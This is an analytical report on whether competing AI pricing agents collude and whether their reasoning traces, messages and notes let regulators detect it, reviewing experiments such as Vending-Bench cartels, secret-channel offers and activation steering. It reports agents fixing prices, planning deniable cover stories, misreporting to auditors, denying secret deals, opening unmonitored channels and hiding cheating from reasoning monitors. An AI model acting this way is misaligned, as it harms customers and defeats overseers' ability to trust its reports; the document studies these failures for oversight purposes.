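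The agents' pricing fits their notes, but competitive sellers react to their rivals too. By the demand formula, a seller that cared only about its next sale would respond to a rival's 10-cent cut by cutting its own price by about 4 cents, if it expected the rival's new price to last. The agents reacted much less than this, so the regression doesn't prove that they were punishing anyone. It also covers only the price changes that happened to occur. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

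### Notes and explanations under supervision

Firms and regulators may ask an agent to justify its prices, and the agent then writes for an outside reader as well as for itself. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared the two kinds of writing in a repeated pricing game with two sellers and a regulator. Each agent kept private notes, publicly justified its price and filled in a structured flag that disclosed its own conduct. The regulator either logged the prices without interfering, asked for one revision or vetoed prices.

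The most effective kind of oversight depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and the request for a revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept charging more than the competitive price whatever the regulator did.

DeepSeek's notes treated the regulator's cap as a target to exceed, and GPT-5.4 mini's treated it as a limit to stay just under. Claude's notes presented the cap as something the agent had discovered about the market. Someone who read only those notes might conclude that the agent had found the competitive price by experiment, when in fact a regulator had imposed it.

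Anto and Vazquez distinguish two ways an agent's text can mislead an auditor. In what they call cosmetic compliance, the agent's private notes contain its strategy but its public justification omits it. In the other, the notes don't clearly reveal the strategy either, so the auditor can't monitor the agent by reading them.

Cosmetic compliance resembles the false explanations that cartel members give their customers. An investigator can expose it by obtaining the agent's notes and comparing them with its messages, although a mismatch is weaker evidence from a language model than from a manager. When the notes are also uninformative, their innocent appearance is only weak evidence of innocence, and the investigator has to rely on prices.

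The structured flag was the clearest of the three texts across the models, perhaps because a fixed question leaves less room for vague wording. But no single text reliably showed how the agent understood the rule. Anto and Vazquez say this is because agents write all three for their own purposes and not for an auditor.

### Messages between competing agents

Fish and colleagues suggest that collusion could be worse where agents can message each other, and cite an experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI models for safety. In its Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism quotes Andon Labs's warning that this "leads to price wars".

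Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 avoided a price war by organising a cartel, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings. The model proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. All three competitors, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, agreed. Opus 4.6 then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

If the four agents had belonged to real firms, these emails would be direct evidence of an agreement. They contain an offer with specific prices and three acceptances, and the agent's own comment confirms that it meant to coordinate. An investigator would not need plus factors to infer a deal, though it is unsettled whether a court would hold firms liable for a deal that their agents made without being asked. Nobody had told Opus 4.6 to form a cartel, but its instructions were to "do whatever it takes"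 to maximise its bank balance. That is much stronger than the ordinary wording Fish and colleagues used.

Later models varied in how readily they colluded. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude.

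Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to make a deal. The number of emails explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

The agent's reasoning sometimes contained the kind of evidence prosecutors look for in a manager's files. In one run, it described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered making a pricing agreement with a competitor that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Members of the vitamins cartel also prepared cover stories so that they could deny colluding. If a manager had written such a sentence, it would be strong evidence that the manager knew the conduct was wrong. The agent's reasoning shows that a vague email about stabilising the market was meant as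 an offer to fix prices, but it doesn't show what people at the firm knew.

An agent's reasoning can also count in a firm's favour. In Andon Labs' earlier post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 rejected the idea of raising prices with a competitor as "risky and probably against the rules". The website NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a less clear case, in which Fable 5 told a competitor that it "can't and won't" agree to fix prices while privately planning to match the competitor's prices. Taken at face value, the refusal is evidence that there was no agreement, and matching a posted price is lawful. An investigator would still want to check for other messages between the agents, because a careful conspirator would also put a refusal in writing.

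It is uncertain how often real agents would behave like this. The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some of their reasoning relied on the fact that no real customer would be hurt. They might behave better in a real market, or they might mistake it for a simulation and behave the same way.

Auction experiments suggest the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models or one simulation. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all AI agents, traded for eight rounds. Each submitted a sealed offer, and a matched pair traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents' only stated goal was to maximise their cumulative profit. They had a chat channel, but the instructions did not suggest a use for it and allowed them to stay silent.

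Agents running on all 13 models used the channel to coordinate. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Others took turns making the winning offer, much as human cartels rotate contracts. A separate model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4.

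The quoted messages are better evidence than the scores, because the model that assigned the scores was also one of the 13 being tested, and some of its judgements look legally wrong. In one version, sellers could not message other sellers, so a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged trades with a buyer instead, writing "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52". The scoring model gave this 9 out of 10. But when a buyer and a seller agree on a price, it is usually an ordinary sale. Arranging trades in advance may break an exchange's rules, but it isn't price fixing between competitors. The report also doesn't compare prices with and without the chat channel, so it shows that the sellers tried to raise prices but not how far they succeeded.

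### Offers of a secret channel

In the auctions, every agent had a chat channel from the start. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would choose to acquire a secret tool. They offered agents in a competitive game either a private channel to one other player or a set of secret strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse it without penalty. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, who could also refuse.

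Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. But when the researchers removed the words about unfairness and described the same private line neutrally, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen accepted it 58 percent of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tools, the larger models that had almost always accepted did so only 0 to 16 percent of the time.

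These results weaken one of the plus factors, the use of secretive methods such as calls from pay phones. If most models accept a private channel whenever somebody offers one, an agent's having one is weak evidence of collusion. An investigator would learn more by finding out who built the channel and offered it to the agent, since a person probably made that decision.

An agent may try to form a secret alliance and fail. GPT-4.1 accepted the private line every time, but only 30 percent of its attempts led to an alliance, mostly because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Like American Airlines' phone call to Braniff, its rejected invitations are good evidence of intent but not of an agreement.

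The researchers then studied how agents used the channel, this time with four small models. In one game, players lay cards face down and make claims about them, and the next player can challenge a claim as a bluff. The researchers analysed 1,869 secret messages from 31 games. Partners revealed their cards in about 80 percent of the messages and agreed not to challenge each other in about 74 percent.

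Partners challenged 97.6 percent of the time without the channel and 30.7 percent of the time with it. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. This is convincing evidence because the players made a specific promise in their messages and then changed their play in the way they had promised. But the game isn't a market, and these small models are far less capable than the ones a firm would now use to set prices.

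Agents may also conceal such an alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz found that some newer models denied having accepted a secret tool when they expected others to see only their public report. This is another form of cosmetic compliance, which a reader can detect by checking the denial against the log of the original acceptance.

### Agreements that change nothing

Agents in the bluffing game did what they had agreed to do, but agents don't always follow through. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured agents' words and actions separately and found cases of what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often choose actions that don't carry it out.

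Their agents were members of a team and not competitors. In one simulation they divided up software tasks, and in others they scheduled meetings or hospital patients. The researchers gave two team members a secret channel and looked for signs that the pair was benefiting at the others' expense. To score actions, they calculated each agent's regret, which is the reward it could have earned with its best available choice, given what everyone else did, minus the reward it actually earned. They then calculated

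coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the pair

A positive score means the pair came closer to its best possible result than the rest of the team did. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the rating of how collusive the messages looked rose by at least one point for 15 of 19 models, and the pair's advantage also rose for 15. But the models whose messages looked most collusive did not gain the most. The correlation between the two measures across the 19 models was −0.14, too close to zero to indicate a relationship.

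The experiments suggest several reasons why a plan might fail. In the hospital simulation, agents that ran single departments could do little for each other because they had too few options. Pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually succeeded. In the software simulation, some partners tried to manipulate the rest of the team and then both claimed the same attractive task, which left them worse off than if they had not tried.

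The reverse also seemed to happen. When the pair had a secret channel but ordinary instructions, the advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, while the rating of the messages rose by a full point for only 2. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as hidden collusion, but the evidence is weak. Even if the channel had no effect, the advantage would rise by chance for about half of the models, and for 11 or more of them about a third of the time. The channel also let the pair communicate more, which could have helped them even if it had not been secret.

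US law treats collusion on paper much more severely than these scores would, because competitors commit the offence as soon as they agree, even if they lack the market power to make the deal work. The effect on prices still matters in suits for damages, where customers must show that the agreement cost them money. An investigator who looked only at outcomes would therefore miss some illegal agreements. Reading the messages could reveal them, but some of the agreements found this way would have harmed nobody.

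Later prices, even unchanged ones, can help to interpret an ambiguous message. Suppose one firm's agent writes to another that both should stay disciplined. The message looks more like part of a deal if prices then rise together, but it may have been empty talk if both firms go on undercutting each other. Later prices aren't needed to interpret a message that names a price and receives a clear acceptance.

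A Vending-Bench run from the summer of 2026 falls between these cases. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes adds that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and the other two agreed, but Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

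Sol broke the agreement, but it still charged 43 percent more than it paid for the drinks. The deal may therefore have raised prices even though Sol cheated, unless the agents would have charged that much anyway. A cartel member that meant to take part is still liable if it later changed its mind and cheated. It is harder to tell whether Sol ever meant to take part. TechCrunch's account suggests that it saw the price floor as a way to gain an edge over its competitors. If so, a court might doubt that Sol had made the "conscious commitment to a common scheme" that *Monsanto* requires. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had both accepted the floor, so there could still have been an agreement between those two. Sol's emails can't show whether its offer was sincere, because a deceptive offer would look the same. Its notes from before the offer might show that it was deceptive, if they included a plan to undercut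 the others once they had agreed.

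## Whether the reasoning text reports what drives the price

General research on language models gives reasons to doubt that an agent's reasoning trace records why it chose a price, even though the agent writes the trace just before naming the price. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the final answer rarely changed, and larger models generally relied less on what they had written. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions for newer reasoning models. Among the answers that used a hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it was often below 20 percent.

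The newest models also depend less on writing things down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and finds that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in its head, without any written working, that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Choosing a price in a market with two sellers is much easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so a current model could probably do it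 without writing anything. The reasoning text can still be useful. In December 2025, OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable" and that reading their traces worked much better than looking only at their actions and answers.

### Comparing an agent's words with its prices

None of that research was about pricing. Lee and Park asked whether the causes a pricing agent names in its traces match those a statistician can detect in its behaviour. They had two copies of the same model compete in the standard pricing game for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' previous prices and its own total profit so far, reasoned step by step and chose a price between 0 and 4. In about half the runs, the instructions included a reminder that a lower price might attract the competitor's customers.

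The researchers first had a separate model, Qwen-2.5 32B, read every trace and list each claim that one thing affects another. For example, if an agent wrote that it would sell more if its rival's price rose, the model listed a link from the rival's price to the agent's sales. The links could connect eight items: the agent's price, sales, profit and market share, the rival's price and sales, a long-term strategy, and the risk of a price war. A link counted if it appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. Lee and Park checked the results for 40 traces by hand. About 87 percent of the links the model listed were in the text, and it found 93 percent of the links that were there. In most of its mistakes, it assigned an effect to the wrong cause.

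They then looked for links in the behaviour, mainly with a test called Granger causality. The test finds a link if, for example, the rival's past prices improve predictions of the agent's next price beyond what the agent's own past prices can do. They also used a statistical method that can detect more complicated relationships, and counted a link if either method found one.

Some models write much more than others and so name more causes. To make the comparison fairer, Lee and Park kept only the four items that every model mentioned: the agent's price, its rival's price, its own sales and its own profit. Four items form six pairs. The overlap between text and behaviour is

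J = pairs linked in both text and behaviour ÷ pairs linked in either

Suppose an agent's traces link five of the six pairs, and its behaviour links four of those five. J is then 4/5, or 0.8. The researchers also calculated φ, the share of the common pairs in which cause and effect run in the same direction in both. They combined the two into a faithfulness score, which simplifies to

C = (3J + 2φ + 1) ÷ 6

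GPT-5 had an average J of 0.917 and an average φ of 0.935, for a score of 0.937, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes a further step that would make the lowest possible score 0, but the published figures fit the formula without that step, so the lowest possible score is actually about 0.17.

### Nine models

The table gives results for two sellers. The last column, intent divergence, separately measures how much an agent's stated intentions differed from its prices, and lower values are better.

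| Model | Runs | Δ as published | Δ recalculated | Faithfulness score | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.232 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.861 | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.892 | 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10 | −0.298 | −0.70 | 0.856 | 0.333 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6 | −0.815 | −1.30 | 0.773 | 0.463 |
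| Gemma 9B | 6 | −0.887 | −1.38 | 0.681 | 0.334 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 10 | −1.134 | −1.67 | 0.699 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −2.196 | −2.90 | 0.672 | 0.352 |

The published Δ values are too high because Lee and Park set both benchmark profits too low. They put profit per potential customer at 0.183 under competition and 0.316 under monopoly, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.3375 at the prices they report. As a result, Δ reaches 1.16 in some rounds, which would mean that the two sellers together earned more than a monopolist could. In the recalculated column, which uses the correct benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still earned more than they would have under competition, but Claude Haiku 4.5 barely did and Mistral 7B earned slightly less.

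The correction also weakens the paper's finding that adding a third seller reduced collusion in all three commercial models. The benchmarks for the three-seller game are about right. With the corrected figures, the reduction is clear only for Sonnet, which scored 0.36 with three sellers. GPT-5 scored about the same in both markets, and Haiku scored slightly higher with three sellers.

The order of the models stays the same, so the correction doesn't affect comparisons based on rank. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between Δ and the faithfulness score (p = 0.43), and conclude that neither predicts the other. But the averages in their table give +0.50 (p of about 0.17). Neither figure is statistically significant with only nine models. Almost all of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from Sonnet, which ranks first for Δ and eighth for faithfulness. Among the other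 eight models the correlation is 0.95, so those that earned more also tended to describe their behaviour more accurately. More capable models may be better both at pricing and at explaining how a market works.

### Why steady prices look unfaithful

Much therefore depends on Sonnet's low score, which may be wrong because Granger causality can only find links between things that change. If two sellers both charge 1.90 for hundreds of rounds, each seller's own past prices already predict its next price perfectly, so the rival's past prices can't improve the prediction. An agent that writes "I'm staying at 1.90 because my competitor is" may be telling the truth, but the test will find no link and lower its faithfulness score. Successful tacit collusion produces steady prices, so the method tends to give the lowest scores to the agents that collude most successfully.

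This may have happened with Sonnet. Its averages fit the formula if one of its six runs had no linked pairs that appeared in both text and behaviour, and the other five had an average score of about 0.78.

The experiment with three sellers supports the same conclusion. Lee and Park recorded whether each agent's traces mentioned each competitor's price, and compared these mentions with the links the test found between the three price series. In one example run, Sonnet's agents all mentioned one another's prices, but the test found only one of the six possible links. In a typical run, Sonnet's prices had settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds. GPT-5's prices went through a price war and a recovery, which provided plenty of price variation for detecting links, and the test found all six links in five of six runs.

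A test that forced one seller to change its price would avoid this problem. The researchers suggest testing agents with hypothetical moves by a competitor, to see whether the stated reasoning still holds in situations that never came up in the game. For example, a test could check whether an agent that says it would match a price cut actually does so.

The score also includes links that describe the market and not the agent's decision, such as the link between sales and profit or between the rival's price and the agent's sales. An agent that understands markets will describe these correctly however it chooses its own price. Only links that lead to the agent's own price can show what drove it. Sales are an especially odd inclusion because the published instructions don't provide sales figures. They don't give the unit cost either, which may be why Llama-3.1 8B often sold at a loss.

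### Testing the paper's title

The results on intent do not support a claim as strong as the one in the subtitle of Lee and Park's study, that monitoring the reasoning of pricing agents cannot reveal collusion.

Lee and Park measured stated intent by using keywords to label each trace competitive, cooperative or neutral. They measured revealed intent by comparing the agent's price with its rival's price in the previous round. A clearly lower price counted as competitive, a clearly higher one as cooperative, and anything in between as neutral. They then calculated the divergence between the proportions of each label in the two sets over the whole run. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets have no label in common.

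The two Claude models had the lowest divergence. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between Δ and divergence is −0.80 (p of about 0.01), calculated from the averages in the table, so models that earned more generally set prices that better matched their stated intentions. The paper acknowledges that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. None of the open models, most of which earned less than they would have under competition, used cooperative language in any trace.

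A reader looking for cooperative intent could thus have flagged the most collusive model. The results do rule out a regulator investigating only the agents whose reasoning is unfaithful, because GPT-5 would pass that check with the highest score while charging more than the competitive price. Faithful reasoning isn't evidence of innocence, but a colluding agent's faithful trace should help an investigator.

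Lee and Park also never tested a monitor by giving the traces to a reader who didn't know the outcome, then counting how many collusive runs the reader caught and how many competitive ones the reader wrongly flagged. Their conclusion is more modest than their title. They conclude that reading traces can't be the only safeguard, which is easy to accept because traces may be revealing for some kinds of models but not others.

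One weakness in the evidence that Sonnet was open about its intentions is that the measure of revealed intent doesn't account for how high prices are. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price are matching each other, so their conduct counts as neutral. An agent that announced in every round that it meant to cooperate, then matched its rival at the monopoly price, would get a divergence of 1, the worst possible score, even though it told the truth. A seller that dropped its price from 3.00 to 2.50 to undercut a rival at 3.00 would count as competitive while still charging far more than a monopolist.

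Low divergence therefore doesn't show how often Sonnet wrote about cooperating. If its two copies always charged nearly the same price, every round would count as neutral. A divergence of 0.096 would then fit a run in which about 18 percent of the traces (more than 50 out of 300) used cooperative language and the rest were neutral. The paper doesn't publish the actual count. Keywords can also mislead, because a sentence about refusing to cooperate with a competitor contains much the same words as one about agreeing to.

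Each model also played only three to five games with each version of the instructions, and results varied a lot between games. Under the profit-focused instructions, Haiku's published Δ was 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across three games.

Even a clear statement of cooperative intent would have limited legal value here, because when agents communicate only through prices, their reasoning can be evidence of tacit collusion at most.

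### Prompted explanations and private reasoning

It is also unclear whether these traces, which the agents wrote on request, were the reasoning that led to the price. GPT-5 reasons privately before it writes anything a customer can see. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI providers let outsiders inspect, lists OpenAI as releasing summaries of this private reasoning but not the original text.

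GPT-5 may therefore have chosen a price in its private reasoning and then written a step-by-step explanation for it. The explanation could still be accurate, and its high score suggests that it described the market well. But the score doesn't cover the private reasoning, which the researchers did not analyse. The explanation is better read as a justification of the price than as a record of how GPT-5 chose it.

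The Claude models may have been different, because Anthropic lets customers decide whether its models reason at length before answering, and Lee and Park don't mention switching this on. If it was off, the step-by-step text was all the reasoning that Sonnet and Haiku wrote. The comparison between Sonnet and GPT-5 may then be between two kinds of text as well as two models.

Investigators will face the same problem with newer systems. Anthropic can return a model's reasoning in full, as a summary, or not at all. According to *Beyond Training*, the company's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default.

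### Changing the price from inside the model

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the position paper in which warnings against collusion backfired, reports a more direct experiment on an open model. The researchers changed the agent's behavior without changing its instructions, then checked whether a reader could detect the change from the reasoning traces.

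They used the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They replayed earlier games to find moments after which the sellers' profits tended to rise and others after which profits tended to fall. They then compared the model's internal activity at these two kinds of moments and used the difference to steer the model as it wrote. Steering in one direction made the agent more competitive, and steering in the other made it more collusive.

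The 7B model also acted as the judge, reading each trace and estimating the probability that the agent was colluding. Later, a panel of seven models, including the original judge, scored the traces from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for the strongest nudge in each direction and for no nudge.

| Nudge | Average price | Δ | Probability of collusion (7B judge) | Probability of a price increase (7B judge) | Collusion score (Llama-3.3-70B) |
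|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards competition | 1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% | 49.5% | 7.60 |
| None | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% | 54.9% | 6.21 |
| Towards collusion | 1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% | 54.4% | 3.22 |

The nudge moved the agents from almost perfectly competitive pricing to most of the way towards monopoly profits, but the judge's estimate of collusion stayed between 32 and 34 percent. Scores averaged over the seven judges had no significant relationship with the nudge and tended to fall as collusion increased. The position paper concludes that the nudge changed the agents' behaviour without changing the meaning of their reasoning, and that such reasoning traces were never a reliable guide to how the model sets prices.

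The scores from individual judges contradict part of that conclusion. As the agents became more collusive, Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than the one setting prices, gave lower scores at every step, from 7.60 to 3.22. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also fell at every step, from 4.66 to 2.68. The scores should have stayed the same if the traces had, so something in the text changed steadily with the nudge. Both judges responded to that change but misinterpreted it.

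Reversing Llama's scores would have put all seven settings in the correct order. This suggests that the traces contained more information about the agents' behaviour than the judges could use. But a monitor couldn't rely on this reversal, because nobody would have known to reverse the scores without first knowing the prices, and doing so might fail on another model.

The 7B judge's other measure, its estimate that a trace pointed to a price increase, also changed in the expected direction with the strength of the nudge (correlation 0.771, p = 0.042). This is weak evidence, because the estimate rose by only about five percentage points between the two extremes and each correlation rests on seven averages. The researchers also applied the nudge at four different places in the model and calculated three text measures for each. If those twelve tests were independent, there would be about a 40%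 chance of at least one reaching this level by luck.

### What the judges were asked

The wording of the question may explain some of the judges' failure. The researchers asked whether the agent was "colluding with the other agent" over prices, which left the judges to decide what kind of collusion that meant. A lawyer might reasonably answer no for every trace, since the agents had no agreement, while an economist might answer yes for some. A more specific question, such as whether the agent expected its rival to match a price increase, might have produced a different result.

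The judges could recognise some kinds of collusion. When the researchers told the agents outright to collude, the 7B judge's estimate rose from 34 to 42 percent and its average score from 3.42 to 6.35. These agents had a Δ of 0.611, lower than the 0.781 reached by agents given the strongest nudge but no instruction to collude. Traces from the agents told to collude probably repeated some of the instruction's wording, which would be easy to spot. An investigator who relied on a judge like this would mostly catch agents whose instructions already revealed the collusion.

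The researchers also looked at examples themselves and thought the judges' ratings largely made sense. One trace that a judge considered collusive included the sentence "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price". The position paper calls such statements textbook examples of collusion. But shops also match a competitor's price in response to a sale across the street, and whether matching raises or lowers prices depends on what the competitor is charging.

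### How far the experiment carries over

Critics could object that the model was small and bad at following instructions, so the link between its reasoning and its choices may have been unusually weak. The nudge also worked on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and brought most of them close to competitive prices. But the position paper reports no judges' scores for those models, so the finding that judges can't detect the change comes from one small model.

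The intervention was also artificial, because the researchers added something to the model's internal activity while it was writing, including while it was writing the price. They may have pushed the price up or down directly and barely changed the reasoning. In that case, the experiment shows that someone can separate a model's price from its reasoning, but not that the two are separate in ordinary use.

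One result bears on this objection because it involved no internal nudge. Agents with the softer prompt, which recommended working with the competitor to raise prices, had a Δ of 0.323. When the researchers added a warning that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts, Δ rose to 0.621, but the judge's estimate of collusion hardly changed, from 35.8 to 35.9 percent. However, the researchers tried nine such combinations of prompt and warning, and only this one had so large an effect, so it could easily be a coincidence.

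The experiment is more directly relevant to a firm that tampers with an open model. Such a firm could nudge the model towards higher prices while giving its agent harmless instructions and keeping complete logs. An investigator who read the instructions and traces might find nothing unusual. The evidence would be in the software that ran the model and in messages between the engineers who built that software.

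Neither study edited a trace to see whether the price changed, although Lanham's team has run this kind of test on answers to general questions. An investigator could stop an agent after it writes its reasoning, replace the sentence about its rival and let it continue to a price. If the price stays the same under many such edits, the sentence probably had little influence. Fish and colleagues did something similar with agents' notes and found small but consistent effects, which show that text an agent reads can influence its price. This result is compatible with the nudge experiment, since a price can depend on both the text and other things.

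### False, silent and misread traces

These experiments involve three kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. A trace can be false, omit the real reason, or be accurate and still mislead its reader.

A trace is false if it names a cause that had no effect. For example, an agent might write that it raised its price because demand was strong when it had really copied its competitor. Lee and Park measure this as the share of links that appear in the text but not in the behaviour, but they don't publish the figure for each model. Their method also can't distinguish a false reason from a true one that had no chance to affect the price, such as a plan to punish price cuts when no competitor made one. The most reliable check is to change the stated cause and run the decision again. If the agent still raises its price when demand is weak, the explanation was wrong.

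A trace is silent if it omits the real cause of a decision. Turpin's models did not mention the pattern of correct answers, and Chen's often did not mention the hints. A pricing agent might react to its rival every round while writing only about its own profit. The decision may be too easy to need written reasoning, or training may have taught the model to leave out certain admissions. Lee and Park measure silence as the share of links that appear in the behaviour but not in the text. Silence about a rival is poor evidence that the agent ignored it. An investigator can still learn from the agent's prices what it responds to, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include actions and other evidence as well as text.

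A reader can misunderstand a trace even when it describes the decision accurately. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and lists a weak monitor among the ways it can fail. The reader may also want information the trace doesn't contain. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about why a model gave an answer from questions about the steps it took. A trace might correctly list every profit calculation an agent made without explaining why the agent rejected the most profitable short-term price.

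Someone reading a pricing agent's reasoning may mainly lack a benchmark, such as the competitive price. Suppose an agent writes that its competitor charged 1.80 last round, that profits have been steady and that it will therefore charge 1.80 again. All of this may be true, and none of it sounds suspicious. But a reader who knows that the competitive price is 1.47 would see that both sellers are charging far more than that. If the agent had written the same sentences about a price of 1.47, it would be describing ordinary competition.

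The judges in the nudge experiment received the agent's reasoning and a question, but not the competitive price. Some of the traces may have looked alike because the agents reasoned in much the same way at different prices. An investigator who can estimate the competitive price could reread those traces and reach a better answer. Rereading won't help if a trace misstates or omits the agent's real reason.

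## How coordination can go missing from the text

Human cartels deliberately leave gaps in their records by using code names and pay phones or shredding files. An AI agent's text can omit coordination even when nobody is trying to hide it. The agent may have had nothing to write down, or its training may have discouraged it from writing certain things. Researchers have seen some of these gaps in collusion experiments, and others only when models cheated at unrelated tasks.

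### Coordination without words

Agents can keep prices high without a written plan that carries over between rounds. The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports experiments in which the agents had no file for notes. Each round's prompt gave them the product details and the history of prices, sales and profits, but not their own earlier reasoning. The small DeepSeek model still reached a Δ of 0.44, so the price history alone was enough to keep prices above the competitive level.

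In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents put apparent collusion into words. In their peer-review simulation, two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of the agents' messages, so neither can send enough for the other to check the work properly. Some agents accept the work anyway, which the researchers treat as collusion.

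Across 48 runs, at least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications for their verdicts and their later reflections, and found collusive reasoning in only 2 of those 229 rounds.

It isn't clear how many of the other 227 rounds involved real collusion. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or showed poor judgement, and an agent that was just too lenient would have no scheme to write about. The count also includes rounds in which only one of the two agents misbehaved. The researchers' working definition of collusion requires communication and a harmful action, but not proof that one caused the other. Most of their activation probes, trained on agents told to collude, did no better or only a little better than chance in this simulation. That would be consistent with poor judgement, but the probes may also be bad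 at recognising collusion that agents weren't told to carry out.

Pricing agents present the same difficulty. An agent that keeps its price high without giving a reason may expect its rival to punish a price cut, or it may never have considered cutting its price.

Coordination that goes missing from the text in this way is mostly tacit collusion, which is lawful. To reach an agreement, the firms or their agents normally have to communicate, which usually leaves messages somewhere even if the reasoning traces contain nothing, but those messages may not be in the agents' logs. If two managers agree on a minimum price by phone and each enters it in an agent's settings, the agents' text will include the price but no record of the agreement.

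Agents may also communicate where nobody is keeping a record. Rose and colleagues cite a recent security incident in which agents in isolated test environments created unmonitored channels between themselves and coordinated attacks on a third party. The incident involved hacking, not price fixing, but an investigator looking for messages between pricing agents could face the same problem. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, where a reader who doesn't know what to look for may miss them.

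### Training that changes the words

Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If training penalises what a model writes about its misconduct, the model may learn to stop writing about it without stopping the misconduct.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first demonstrated this in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its plan in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating.

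Google later did something similar by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

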